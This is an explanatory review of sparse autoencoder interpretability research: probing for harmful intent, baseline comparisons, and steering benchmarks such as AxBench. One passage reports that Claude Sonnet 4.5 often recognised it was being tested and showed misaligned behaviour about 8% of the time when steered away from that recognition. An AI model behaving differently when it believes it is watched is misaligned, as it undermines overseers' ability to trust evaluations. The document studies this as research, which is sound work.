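The team found its probing results disheartening, but they were not enough on their own to make it deprioritise SAE research, although the post's title mentions both and could suggest that one caused the other. The team also pointed to parallel projects by other groups on probing, removing knowledge from models ("unlearning") and steering, all with negative results. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

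The team was also worried that so few studies had compared SAEs properly with baselines and found an advantage. Most of those that had concerned somewhat niche or contrived tasks. One involved the concept of a regular expression (a search pattern used in code), which an SAE can probably represent easily. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find convincing cases where they beat baselines.

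Researchers at Anthropic, by contrast, had found a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting misuse related to biology. They used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, which helps when the relevant evidence is spread out. The DeepMind team gained little from this method on its own task. The team suspected that the model was already collecting the information about harmful intent at the end of the user's message, where a probe could read it from a single position.

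The parallel studies were also not fully independent. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the DeepMind report and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues. This doesn't make either result less accurate, but they probably brought some of the same views on what counts as a fair test to both projects.

Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to be a game-changer any time soon and plausibly never would be, and they speculated that the field had somewhat over-invested in them. They denied that SAEs were useless or that everyone should stop working on them. They still expected SAEs to be good for exploring unexplained behaviour, and said they might return to the subject if someone made progress on the main flaws. They were wary of predicting which flaws would last, because it is extremely hard to distinguish a fundamental problem from one that better training would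 fix. They advised others to spend much less effort on small improvements in reconstruction and sparsity, and more on understanding and fixing the flaws that limit SAEs on downstream tasks.

### Would a perfect SAE have passed?

The most substantial criticism came from Sam Marks, who had used SAEs in his own research. The discussion started on X, and Marks copied it into the comments below the post. Nanda had explained that people originally hoped SAEs would find concepts nobody was looking for, represent them crisply, and break down the activations completely. He thought the first hope was still promising and that the probing experiment tested the other two.

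Marks replied that it didn't, since sparse probes might fail to generalise better even with a perfect SAE. In his view, the team had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts.

Nanda answered that he had changed his mind because of several pieces of evidence, of which this experiment was only one, and that it had received too much attention because it was the most striking. His team disagreed about how much weight to give it. But he maintained that SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been content with a score slightly below the linear probe's, but not with one far below it.

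By the time of the exchange, the team had already conceded a good part of Marks's point. In the post, Smith and colleagues write that they had become much more confused about whether even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on OOD data. They suggest several reasons why their sparse probes might have failed:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly.
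- It may be a simple combination of concepts that the SAE has learned only in a blurred form.
- Some of the necessary concepts may be missing from the dictionary.
- The latents may represent spurious correlations just as well as the true signal.

The DeepMind researchers guessed that several of these explanations were true at once. Blurred or missing concepts would be faults of the SAEs that better training might fix. If harmful intent isn't a simple concept, the problem may be more fundamental, though the researchers admit that harmful intent could also just be a vague category that depends on who wrote the labels.

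Marks's argument is convincing for the sparse probes, but it doesn't cover the probes trained on reconstructions. A perfect SAE would reproduce the activations exactly, so a probe trained on its reconstructions would lose nothing. The loss of 0.048 on the OOD test therefore counts against these SAEs, and Marks agreed that poor reconstruction should lower people's opinion of SAEs specifically. The experiment supports the claim that the team's SAEs were incomplete in a way that mattered for this task, but gives much weaker support to the claim that sparse probes would have won with a better SAE.

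The two also disagreed about what kind of method had beaten SAEs. Marks doesn't count a linear probe as an interpretability method if people use it only as a classifier and never look at the direction it finds. On that view, SAEs lost to ordinary machine learning, and the result should make people think interpretability as a whole is less necessary than they had believed. Arthur Conmy, a member of the DeepMind team, agreed with most of this. He said he had become more pessimistic about interpretability in general and had been doing little of it since the first experiments.

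Marks thought a fairer test would let a person read the latents and decide which ones the classifier may use. He and his colleagues had done something similar with a classifier for biographies that had picked up on people's gender. They found and removed the latents related to gender, without needing data labelled for gender. Marks admitted that someone had since got good results on the same task by just deleting gendered words from the text. This made him less confident that the method would work on harder problems, though he still thought the idea behind it was sound.

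A reader of the post by Smith and colleagues raised another possibility, that the SAE had found the model's own concept and the benchmark measured a different one. If the model's concept agreed with the benchmark's "harmful intent" in 98% of cases, a linear probe trained on the benchmark's labels would fit the benchmark, while a sparse probe would be limited to the model's concept. The latent would then score worse even though it gave the more accurate picture of the model. The reader thought that failing to predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it was about to refuse, would be stronger evidence against SAEs.

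This can't be the whole explanation, because a linear probe on the real activations found a direction that worked on new data from other sources, so the benchmark's concept was available in the model in some form. But it is a good reason to test SAEs on both predicting behaviour and matching human labels.

### How much one failed task can show

Smith and colleagues found it unexpectedly hard to decide how much a success or failure on a downstream task should change their view of SAEs, which they compared to a hammer in search of a nail. A single success may come from a lucky choice of task, and SAEs that fail on one task might still work well on other important ones. Even several successes may not justify the resources needed to train and research SAEs. A method can also succeed for reasons unrelated to why people expected it to work.

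Failures can still add up, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an excellent tool would beat the baseline on half of the tasks people try, and a mediocre one on a tenth of them. Someone who starts out thinking the two are equally likely should, after one failure, put the chance that the tool is mediocre at about 64%. After four independent failures, this rises to about 91%. The team reasoned similarly. It considered no single result decisive but found the whole collection hard to explain if SAEs were a breakthrough.

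The calculation assumes that an excellent SAE would win this kind of probing test more often than a mediocre one, which Marks disputed. If an excellent SAE wouldn't win more often, losing the test isn't evidence against SAEs. And if the failures have a common cause, such as a type of task that doesn't suit SAEs, four of them are weaker evidence than four independent failures would be.

Peng, Movva and colleagues think the negative results have a common cause. They argue that these results all concern known concepts, while the recent successes come from looking for unknown ones. They sort tasks by whether the concept is an input or an output. In probing for harmful intent, the concept is an input, because the researchers know what they want to detect before they start. In discovery, it is an output, as when a researcher wants to know what unexpected concept is biasing a model's decisions,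 or which features of a medical text predict a patient's health.

Nanda had said much the same in his exchange with Marks, describing most of the impressive uses of SAEs as discovery and generating hypotheses. He leaned towards thinking that discovery should be the field's central focus, but he wasn't certain and could see good arguments either way. Another participant wasn't sure that SAEs were better at discovery than methods that take fewer resources, including ones that need no access to a model's activations. Marks gave an example from his own work, a game in which teams had to uncover a model's hidden objective. SAEs had seemed useful for this, but searching the training data by meaning turned out to be a good baseline. Discovery needs baselines as much as detection does, and researchers had only begun to try them.

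### A set of notes that became a reference

The team presented the post as a list of "snippets", and parts of it are unfinished. It still contains two notes in capitals to add a link or a reference, and a reviewer would probably have asked the team to reconcile its differing statements about how many latents a probe needs.

The informal format also let the DeepMind team report a result, say that they were confused about it and explain how it had changed their plans, whereas researchers are expected to defend a claim in a conference paper. Critics could reply on the same page, and some of the best arguments about the experiment are in the comments. The parallel study by Kantamneni and colleagues appeared at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. Readers who only follow conference papers could therefore learn that SAEs had done badly at probing, but not that one of the largest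 groups working on them had changed its priorities.

Later writers have used the findings with varying care. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reasonably says that a growing number of negative results on downstream tasks casts doubt on whether SAEs recover meaningful features. But negative results can be exaggerated as they spread, just as positive ones can. The forum post *Why SAE in LLM Is False*, for example, links to the DeepMind report while arguing that the most basic mathematical assumptions behind SAEs are wrong. The DeepMind team did not claim this. It found SAEs useful for cleaning its own data and recommended keeping them as a tool.

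### What the team has done with SAEs since

At the start of December 2025, the Google DeepMind team set out its new direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had given up the aim of almost completely reverse-engineering networks and now wanted to work on specific safety problems, starting with the simplest method that might work. The change went well beyond SAEs. Nanda made the same case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). A few months before the team set out this direction, Wiblin had introduced an interview with Nanda by saying that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

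The team criticized its own SAE work more strongly in the December statement than in the March report. It thought it had made significant tactical errors in 2024 by measuring progress through reconstruction and sparsity. Its new designs had improved these scores, but nobody knew how a lower reconstruction error affected what an SAE could do, or how low the error had to be. The team felt it had learned far more from downstream tasks, including the probing experiment, and doubted it could have reached a confident decision about SAEs without them.

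The team concluded that the prediction that sparse probes would generalise better "by and large seems to have been false". A footnote cites a counterexample by Nguyen and others, in which SAEs seemed better for building classifiers that detect personal information, although they still did worse on English-only data. Overall, the team judged that SAEs are powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but that researchers who already know what they want to study do better to build a dataset for it.

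The team's new example of this came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had found no misaligned behaviour, partly because the model often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model away from this recognition, it showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. The best steering direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. A year earlier, the DeepMind team would have predicted that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier.

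The March experiment rested on the argument that a promising tool should be able to do something useful now. By this time, the team had made that its general rule for choosing projects. The team recommended exploring a new idea for a limited period, ideally about two weeks, and dropping it if no objective task could confirm the findings. One commenter on Google DeepMind's statement objected that nobody can foresee what the most important discoveries will be good for, and gave the example of Darwin trying to predict the effects of the theory of evolution before he had thought of it. The team had anticipated a similar objection and said it might be right. Its members disagreed about how much undirected research the field needs, but they expected researchers to do too much of it anyway because it is enjoyable.

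Three weeks later the same team released a very large collection of SAEs. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, it covers every layer of all ten models in the Gemma 3 family, which have up to 27 billion parameters, and some of the SAEs have a million latents. In the announcement, the team repeated that fundamental SAE research remains a low priority and offered the collection as a tool for others. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) write in *Gemma Scope 2* that they released it because of a surge in work using SAEs to study how models carry out tasks in several steps. This fits the March report, which recommended SAEs for exploring unexplained behaviour in models.

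The new SAEs also build on experiments from the March report. The team fine-tuned the SAEs for chat models on real conversations. It also adopted a version of a training change that it had published in March with little testing. The change targets latents that are active on a large share of all tokens and often seem to have no clear meaning. The usual sparsity penalty depends on the average number of active latents, so two latents that each fire on 10% of tokens receive the same penalty as one that fires on 19% and one that fires on 1%. The change adds a term based on the square of each latent's frequency, which is 0.0200 for the first pair and 0.0362 for the second, so training now favours the even split. With a strong version of this penalty, McDougall and colleagues eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

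In March, Google DeepMind's researchers had warned that the change might just split one obscure latent into several equally obscure ones, and that they hadn't tried it on tasks such as probing or steering. The evaluations of Gemma Scope 2 don't settle this. They measure reconstruction, sparsity, how often latents fire, and how well another AI model can explain them, and McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed, reliable measure of an SAE's quality. The company's public page, *Gemma Scope*, sounds more confident, likening SAEs to microscopes and saying that the new training method helps them detect more useful concepts and "resolve flaws". The technical paper lists how SAEs compare with simple baselines on downstream tasks as an open problem for other researchers.

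## How did one probing study turn from a positive result into a negative one?

Comparisons between SAEs and simple baselines are easy to get wrong, and one team has left a public record of how this happened. In late 2024, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels posted the results of a two-week research sprint supervised by Neel Nanda as part of the MATS mentoring programme. In the post's title, they asked what SAE probing is good for and answered "Absolutely something!" In February 2025, the team expanded the post into a paper, where they reported no consistent advantage for SAE probes over ordinary ones. They then removed the answer from the post's title and added a note at the top saying that the results had become much more negative.

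If these careful researchers had stopped after the sprint, their public result would have been positive, and outsiders would have had little reason to doubt it.

### What the first version found

An SAE computes its latents from the model's activations, so a linear probe on those activations has at least as much information as a probe on the latents. The team therefore didn't expect SAE probes to perform better when clean training data was plentiful. It hoped they would perform better when a good probe is hard to learn, since using only a few latents, as in Google DeepMind's experiment, should leave little room to fit misleading patterns.

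The team tested this on more than 60 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising spam, judging whether a sentence is grammatical and identifying the gender of a historical figure. The activations came from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

In the first experiment, the number of training examples ranged from 2 to 1,024. SAE probes beat the best of five ordinary methods in 27% of comparisons, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 examples. In the second, the team trained the probes on 1,024 examples with some labels flipped, then tested them on correct labels. With 30% of the labels flipped, SAE probes beat logistic regression (the standard way to train a linear probe) on more than 40% of the datasets, and with more labels flipped, they won on over 60%.

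Kantamneni and Engels reported that SAE probes lost most of the time, and that both their largest wins and their largest losses came when there was little data. They also found no advantage when one class was much rarer than the other or when the test data came from a different source. Even so, they concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit.

A win rate of 27% doesn't show this by itself, because some of the SAE wins could be luck. If six methods were equally good and their test scores differed only by chance, each would come first about 17% of the time. Even real wins only help a practitioner who can tell beforehand which tasks the SAE probe will win.

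The team had also used test scores to make choices that a practitioner would have to make without them. It picked its SAE by how often each candidate beat the baselines on the test data, which favours candidates that did well by chance. It also picked the best baseline by test score, but did so to make the comparison harder for the SAE.

### How the quiver-of-arrows test works

For the paper, the team designed a test that measures what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available. It calls this the "quiver of arrows", where each probing method is an arrow. For each dataset, the test works as follows:

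1. Train the five ordinary methods, which are logistic regression, logistic regression on a compressed version of the activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Try ten settings for each.
2. Score them on validation data, which are labelled examples held back from training, and choose the method with the highest AUC.
3. Record the chosen method's AUC on the test data, which played no part in the choice.
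4. Add the SAE probes to the list, choose again by validation AUC, and record the new choice's test AUC.
5. Subtract the first test score from the second.

If P is the set of ordinary methods and P′ is the same set with SAE probes added, the gain is

gain = AUC_test(best of P′ on validation) − AUC_test(best of P on validation).

Because practitioners choose a method by its validation score, an SAE probe improves their test result only if it beats the best ordinary method on both validation and the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best ordinary method scores 0.90 on validation and 0.88 on the test. A practitioner would choose an SAE probe that scores 0.91 on validation and 0.86 on the test, and would lose 0.02 on the test. They would reject an SAE probe that scores 0.89 on validation and 0.90 on the test, and so would gain nothing from it.

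The team first ran this test on 113 datasets under standard conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples. SAE probes had the best validation score on 14 datasets, and adding them to the quiver slightly lowered the average test score. Scores on the other 99 datasets did not change, so the whole decrease came from those 14.

The test may be a little unfair to SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues added six SAE probes, using 16 or 128 latents from each of three sizes of SAE, and every extra candidate is another chance for one to be selected because it did well on the validation data by luck. They acknowledge this problem, but answer that the best SAE probe also does worse on average than the baseline when they compare the two directly on test scores, so the selection procedure can't fully explain the negative result. They also acknowledge a slight leak in SAEs' favor, since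 they used test scores on the standard tasks to decide which SAEs and how many latents to use.

### What happened to the early wins

The paper covers four difficult settings, which the team calls regimes: scarce data, class imbalance, label noise (wrong labels in the training data) and covariate shift (out-of-distribution test data).

| Setting | First version | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | SAE probes won 35% of comparisons with fewer than 34 examples | No average gain |
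| Wrong labels | SAE probes won on over 60% of datasets at the highest noise levels | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | No advantage | No average gain |
| Different test data | Mostly too close to call, with clear losses on translated text | SAE probes often did worse |

The first version had found its clearest advantage on small datasets, but when the team tried 20 training-set sizes in the scarce-data setting, they found no meaningful average improvement from SAE probes at any of them. With only a few examples, many methods get a perfect validation score. The team broke these ties in favour of the SAE probe, so the method selected from the quiver was usually an SAE probe when data were scarcest. The test would therefore have shown an average advantage for SAE probes if there had been one.

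The reversal on wrong labels is harder to explain. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, Kantamneni and Engels say they had been excited when SAE probes won on some very noisy datasets. But when they chose methods by validation score instead of taking the highest test score, they couldn't reliably tell whether the SAE probe or the baseline would do better. They concluded that their earlier choices had probably been right by chance.

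However, the paper's main comparison on wrong labels doesn't use validation scores to choose between probes, because some of the validation labels are wrong too. It compares logistic regression with one fixed SAE probe, which uses 128 latents from an SAE with about 16,000. The first version had used 100 latents from an SAE with a million. The different SAE may therefore account for part of the reversal, and the published results can't separate this from the effect of choosing probes more carefully. In an appendix, the team reports that the SAE probe still had the higher test score in many individual cases but performed poorly as the share of wrong labels grew, which is where the first version had found the largest advantage for SAE probes.

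The results on different test data changed less, and the paper explains them better. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the team translated the test prompts into French. The team then had a language model translate the phrase into 15 languages. The latent responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one. It detected something closer to an English expression than to the concept of a living room that its Neuronpedia label would suggest.

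Kantamneni and colleagues also considered whether the SAE probes were relying on latents unrelated to the task. They used a language model to rank eight latents by the relevance of their descriptions, then dropped the lowest-ranked ones. This improved the scores on two of three tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the SAE probes had lost on the new data. The descriptions were also an unreliable guide. For the living-room task, the model ranked a latent for laboratory equipment last, but that latent had the highest score of the eight on the French prompts.

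The team repeated its core experiments on another model, Llama-3.1-8B, with SAEs from a different group. SAE probes again had no advantage on average, although they did well on a few datasets. A flaw in one set of SAEs is therefore less likely to explain the negative result. The team didn't repeat its tests on translated or otherwise altered prompts with Llama.

### Ordinary probes found the same flaws

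In the first version of the study, the team was most excited about using SAEs to find problems in datasets. In one dataset, the task was to tell human text from ChatGPT text. A single latent did this with an AUC of about 0.8, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The team checked the data and found that the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop, while the human texts were more likely to end in a space. A probe could therefore do well on this dataset without learning much about how AI text differs from human text.

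Kantamneni and Engels initially thought that only an SAE probe could have revealed this. Nanda suggested checking this by running the ordinary logistic regression probe over a large collection of general text to see which tokens it responded to most. They ran it on 2.8 million tokens and were surprised to find that it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

Something similar happened with CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and it often looked right when it disagreed with the labels. For example, the dataset labels "He will can go" as grammatical. The team later found that logistic regression picked out similar labelling mistakes, including "Susan hopes herself to sleep".

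To estimate how many labels were wrong, the team asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences. The majority vote differed from the label for 25% of them, compared with 13% when the dataset's creators ran a similar check with human judges. The prompt may partly explain the higher figure. The sprint team had found that the models' answers depended on its wording, and had settled on a version that also required correct punctuation.

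One positive result from the first version still held after this check. On the sentences with apparently wrong labels, the single latent still matched the majority vote more often than logistic regression did. But the two had about the same accuracy over all the sentences, so the latent must have done somewhat worse on those with correct labels. The latent could help find labelling errors, but the result doesn't show that it was better at identifying grammatical sentences.

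SAEs also kept a practical advantage, because Neuronpedia already has descriptions of many latents, and looking them up takes much less work than running a probe over millions of tokens. An ordinary probe also gives only one direction to examine, while an SAE probe can be split into several latents. The authors think inspecting an ordinary probe would fail on some datasets, for instance if the misleading pattern were only the second or third most important thing the probe had learned. They haven't tested this, but it is a reasonable argument for using SAEs to inspect data even if they make worse classifiers.

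### How a better baseline removed most of a gain

The experiments so far gave each probe the activations at the last token of the prompt. On a random sample of their datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues also tried max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest value across the prompt. Anthropic's researchers had used this method when they reported a slight advantage for SAE probes.

Using only the last token, SAE probes beat the baseline on 2.2% of the datasets. With max-pooling, the figure rose to 19.6%. But max-pooling let the SAE probes use the whole prompt while the baseline still used only the last token, so the gain might have come from the extra text rather than the SAE.

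Anthropic's researchers had given their baseline information from the whole prompt by taking the highest value of each number in the activations across all tokens. This works poorly because a single number in the raw activations rarely stands for one concept, so its highest value isn't very informative.

The team therefore built a baseline that learns which tokens matter. If x₁ to xₙ are the activations at the n tokens of a prompt, its score is

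score = a₁(x₁·v) + a₂(x₂·v) + … + aₙ(xₙ·v).

The vector v does the same job as the weights of an ordinary linear probe. The numbers a₁ to aₙ are positive, add up to 1 and determine how much each token counts. To get them, the probe computes exp(xₜ·q) for each token and divides it by the sum of these values over all tokens. Here q is a second vector learned in training. For a harmful-request detector, training could produce a q that gives most of the weight to the few words that reveal what the user wants.

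The team then used validation scores to choose between the last token and the whole prompt for both the SAE probes and the baselines. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

This is still higher than 2.2%, so the better baseline removed most but not all of the gain. The paper describes a sample of 60 datasets, but the three percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. With so few wins, a handful of datasets could change the percentages considerably. The new comparison may also slightly favor the baseline, which could learn which tokens to use while the SAE probes relied on max-pooling. Giving the SAE probes the same kind of learned weighting would show how much this matters.

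Even so, someone could easily have published the 19.6% as evidence for SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues point to a similar weakness in a 2025 study by Gallifant and others, which found that SAE probes beat baselines on safety-related datasets. The SAE probes in that study used the whole prompt, while the baselines used a single token. The study also simplified each latent to "on" or "off", which made the SAE probes worse when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it in their own experiment.

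### Why the team kept looking

In their *Takeaways* post, Kantamneni and Engels write that they were repeatedly "initially tricked" by promising results for SAEs. Each time, the improvements disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline. They found this discouraging because they "really wanted SAEs to win", but they came to see a rigorous negative result as an important contribution.

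The authors hoped SAEs would work, which makes their negative result somewhat more credible. That hope also shows why the first version was so easy to believe. A researcher who wants a method to work has little reason to keep searching for a better baseline once the method has outperformed the ones already tested, particularly at the end of a two-week sprint. Nothing in the first post was dishonest, and its main weakness was that some of the comparisons were too easy.

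Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and improve the baselines until the new method loses. But the team worked on the SAEs too. It tested several sizes, two ways of using the whole prompt, and eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. This is also evidence against the negative result being due to an outdated SAE design.

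The team published the positive result in an informal post and the negative one in a peer-reviewed paper at ICML, the opposite of what one might expect from publication bias. By the time of the ICML paper, they had much more to show reviewers, including nearly twice as many datasets and a new way of comparing methods.

### Was it fair to use one layer?

A commenter on the *Takeaways* post doubted that even an ideal SAE would do well in these tests, and Marks had a similar doubt about Google DeepMind's experiment on harmful intent. The paper acknowledges that a perfect list of the model's concepts might help a probe only a little. It suggests testing this on small models trained on board games, where researchers know the true concepts.

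Nanda replied, much as he did to Marks, that the results matter little for discovering unknown features but made him less optimistic about other uses.

The commenter then objected more specifically to the team's use of layer 20 for every task, which the team had chosen because the ordinary methods did best there on average. For a particular task, the model might represent the relevant concept clearly at layer 12, for example, but only indirectly at layer 20. An ordinary probe can make up for this by combining many weakly related directions, while a probe with only a few latents has less to combine. The commenter proposed extending the quiver to include every method at several layers.

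Nanda said he would be surprised if this made a big difference, but agreed that using one layer favours ordinary probes somewhat.

The paper's results support him on some of the tasks. At layer 20, one latent detected "living room" in English almost perfectly, and another identified fake news with an AUC of 0.97. On tasks like these, a different layer could hardly have improved the SAE probe's score on familiar data. The objection is stronger for tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows logically from another, where the model may not have a clear concept at any layer. The experiments on Llama don't resolve it, because the team again used the layer where the ordinary methods did best.

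## Which other failures of sparse autoencoders have been reported, and have they held up?

Besides detecting concepts, researchers hoped to use SAE latents to control what a model writes, remove dangerous knowledge from it and discover problems that nobody had thought to look for. They have since reported failures or disappointing comparisons in all three areas, and some of these reports have drawn replies with better results. Other experiments raise the more basic question of whether SAEs find real structure in a model or would score about as well if much of their content were random.

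### Steering in AxBench

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic showed that turning up a single SAE latent could change what one of the company's Claude models wrote. This didn't show whether SAEs were better than other methods, including simply asking the model. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) therefore compared SAEs with ten other ways of getting a model to include a given concept in its answers. Most of the team worked at Stanford, and they hadn't developed the SAEs they tested.

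They used Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts were short descriptions of SAE latents, written by a language model and taken from Neuronpedia, so each concept came with a latent that was supposed to represent it. For the methods that need training data, they generated 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

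To steer with a latent, the team added its direction, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the model's activations while the model answered an ordinary instruction. For each concept it tried 14 strengths, picked the best one on five instructions and scored it on five others. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and read as fluent text (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

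score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a zero on any rating makes the score zero. A steered model therefore scores zero for a fluent, helpful answer that leaves out the concept.

The team also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text. These are the averages for some of them:

| Method | What represents the concept | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
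|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | a written instruction | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | a small set of extra trained weights | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | a direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | average activation with the concept minus the average without it | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | the latent with the matching description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, chosen with training examples | the latent that best separates the examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
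| Linear probe | a direction trained to classify | 0.098 | 0.940 |

SAEs did badly at both detection and steering. The difference in means had a higher average steering score than the SAEs, but it beat them on only 59% of concepts (counting ties as half). The linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered even worse than the SAEs. The MATS researchers who compared directions for pleasantness in 2023 had seen a milder version of this pattern.

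The detection scores suggest that many of the descriptions were wrong. When the team chose a latent using its training examples instead of the Neuronpedia description, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, about the same as the 0.914 from a classifier that only counts words. The SAEs often had a usable latent for the concept, but the description pointed to a different one.

A wrong description of a latent hurts only the SAE. Suppose Neuronpedia labels a latent "Golden Gate Bridge" when it responds to bridges in general. The other methods are unaffected because they learn from texts about the Golden Gate Bridge, but steering with the latent makes the model write about other bridges. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs' poor performance is at least partly due to the automatic descriptions. But choosing a latent by how well it detected the concept didn't improve steering, so better descriptions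 of what latents detect might not have been enough.

Wu and colleagues also had a stake in the comparison, because they introduced one of the methods, ReFT-r1, in the same paper. It did best among the methods that edit activations. Boulesteix and Eugster's warning about comparisons by a method's inventors applies here, although Wu and colleagues also reported that prompting beat ReFT-r1 by a wide margin.

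### Choosing latents by their effects

A few months later, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that AxBench had used the wrong latents. Neuronpedia's descriptions are based on the texts that make a latent fire, which may reveal little about the effect of turning it up. For example, a latent in an early layer of Gemma 2 fires on the word "primary". Turning it up far enough made the model keep repeating "school", as if completing the phrase "primary school". By contrast, turning up a latent in a later layer, whose direction favours the word "hair", produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

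The researchers proposed an "output score" to find latents of the useful kind. It works as follows:

1. List the 20 tokens that the latent's direction favours most, by feeding the direction straight into the last step of the model, where activations become word predictions.
2. Give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and turn the latent up strongly.
3. Take the listed token that now ranks highest among the model's predictions, and compute P = (1 − r/V)·p, where p is its probability, r its rank and V the number of tokens the model knows.
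4. Subtract the value of P without the intervention.

A latent gets a high output score if turning it up makes the model much more likely to produce the words its direction favours. Latents that fired on their favoured words rarely had high output scores. The two kinds mostly occur in different layers, with latents that fire on their favoured words common in early layers and those with high output scores common in late ones.

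The researchers then ran AxBench on Gemma 2 9B using only latents with high output scores.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE in the new study, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE in the new study, high output scores only | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as reported in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, as reported in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

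Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement from filtering, but their SAEs already scored well above the AxBench figures before any filtering. This unexplained difference between the two set-ups accounts for about three quarters of the improvement at layer 31 and about 30% at layer 20, and filtering accounts for the rest.

The filter also removes concepts from the test. Even a threshold ten times lower than the one that produced the best scores excluded about 60% of latents across all layers. The filtered SAE scores therefore cover only concepts with an effective latent, while the scores for ReFT-r1 and prompting cover all 500. Steering towards one of the missing concepts would require another method.

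Even so, other researchers have confirmed that the output score helps. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, applied it to 90 SAEs they had trained. Average steering scores rose from 0.133 to 0.233 on Gemma 2 2B, from 0.171 to 0.292 on Qwen 2.5 3B and from 0.142 to 0.255 on Gemma 2 9B.

They also proposed a different criterion, which measures how much turning up a latent changes the model's confidence in its most likely next token. This raised the averages further, to 0.328, 0.399 and 0.289. In their abstract, they claim a 52.52% improvement over the output score, but the averages are only 13% to 41% higher. The larger figure seems to come from subtracting percentages. Relative to unselected latents, the new criterion improved scores by 146%, 133% and 104% on the three models, and the output score improved them by 75%, 70% and 80%, an average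 difference of 52.5 percentage points. The method may also look somewhat better than it is because the team tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the one that steered best.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the descriptions instead. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent and tag, they measured how well the tag could be predicted from the share of a post's tokens on which the latent fired. They kept the 50 best matches that passed some further filters. One filter was the output score, but leaving it out made only a modest difference.

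On several forums, these latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. The researchers also steered with 100 random latents, using the latents' Neuronpedia descriptions, and got scores close to those of Wu and colleagues. The original negative result therefore held up under its own conditions, but the new result suggests that those conditions were unfavourable to SAEs.

The comparison with LoRA is loose, however. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, where it was tested on different concepts at different layers, and they tested SAEs only on the best-matched tags. Prompting also did better on Stack Exchange tags than on Neuronpedia descriptions, so some of the SAEs' gain may come from easier concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that the SAEs also nearly caught up with prompting on how well the answers included the concept, which easier concepts alone wouldn't fully explain.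 They say AxBench used one steering strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for every concept, so a difference in how the strength was chosen is unlikely to explain the improvement.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that combining latents with similar directions steers better than using each one alone.

Prompting still does better than SAEs in all these comparisons. The comparison is fair for a task like getting a poem about baseball, because anyone who wants one can take advantage of the model's training to follow instructions, though Jørgensen and Hansen think this training can make prompting seem an unfair baseline. They also call steering "controlled damage" to a model and expect it to be less useful in production. Steering should be more useful where a prompt can't do the job, although SAEs had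 no advantage over simpler steering in the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 described earlier.

### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

Researchers often judge an SAE by how easy its latents are to describe. In the usual automated test, a language model reads texts on which a latent fires, writes a description and then uses it to predict whether the latent will fire on new texts. If the accuracy of these predictions also indicated how well an SAE can be used to steer a model, this test would be a convenient substitute for tests like AxBench.

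Wang and colleagues checked this by comparing every pair of their 90 SAEs, which covered five designs and six levels of sparsity. The more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs. This corresponds to a Kendall's tau of 0.298, on a scale from −1 (the two rankings always disagree) to 1 (they always agree), where 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

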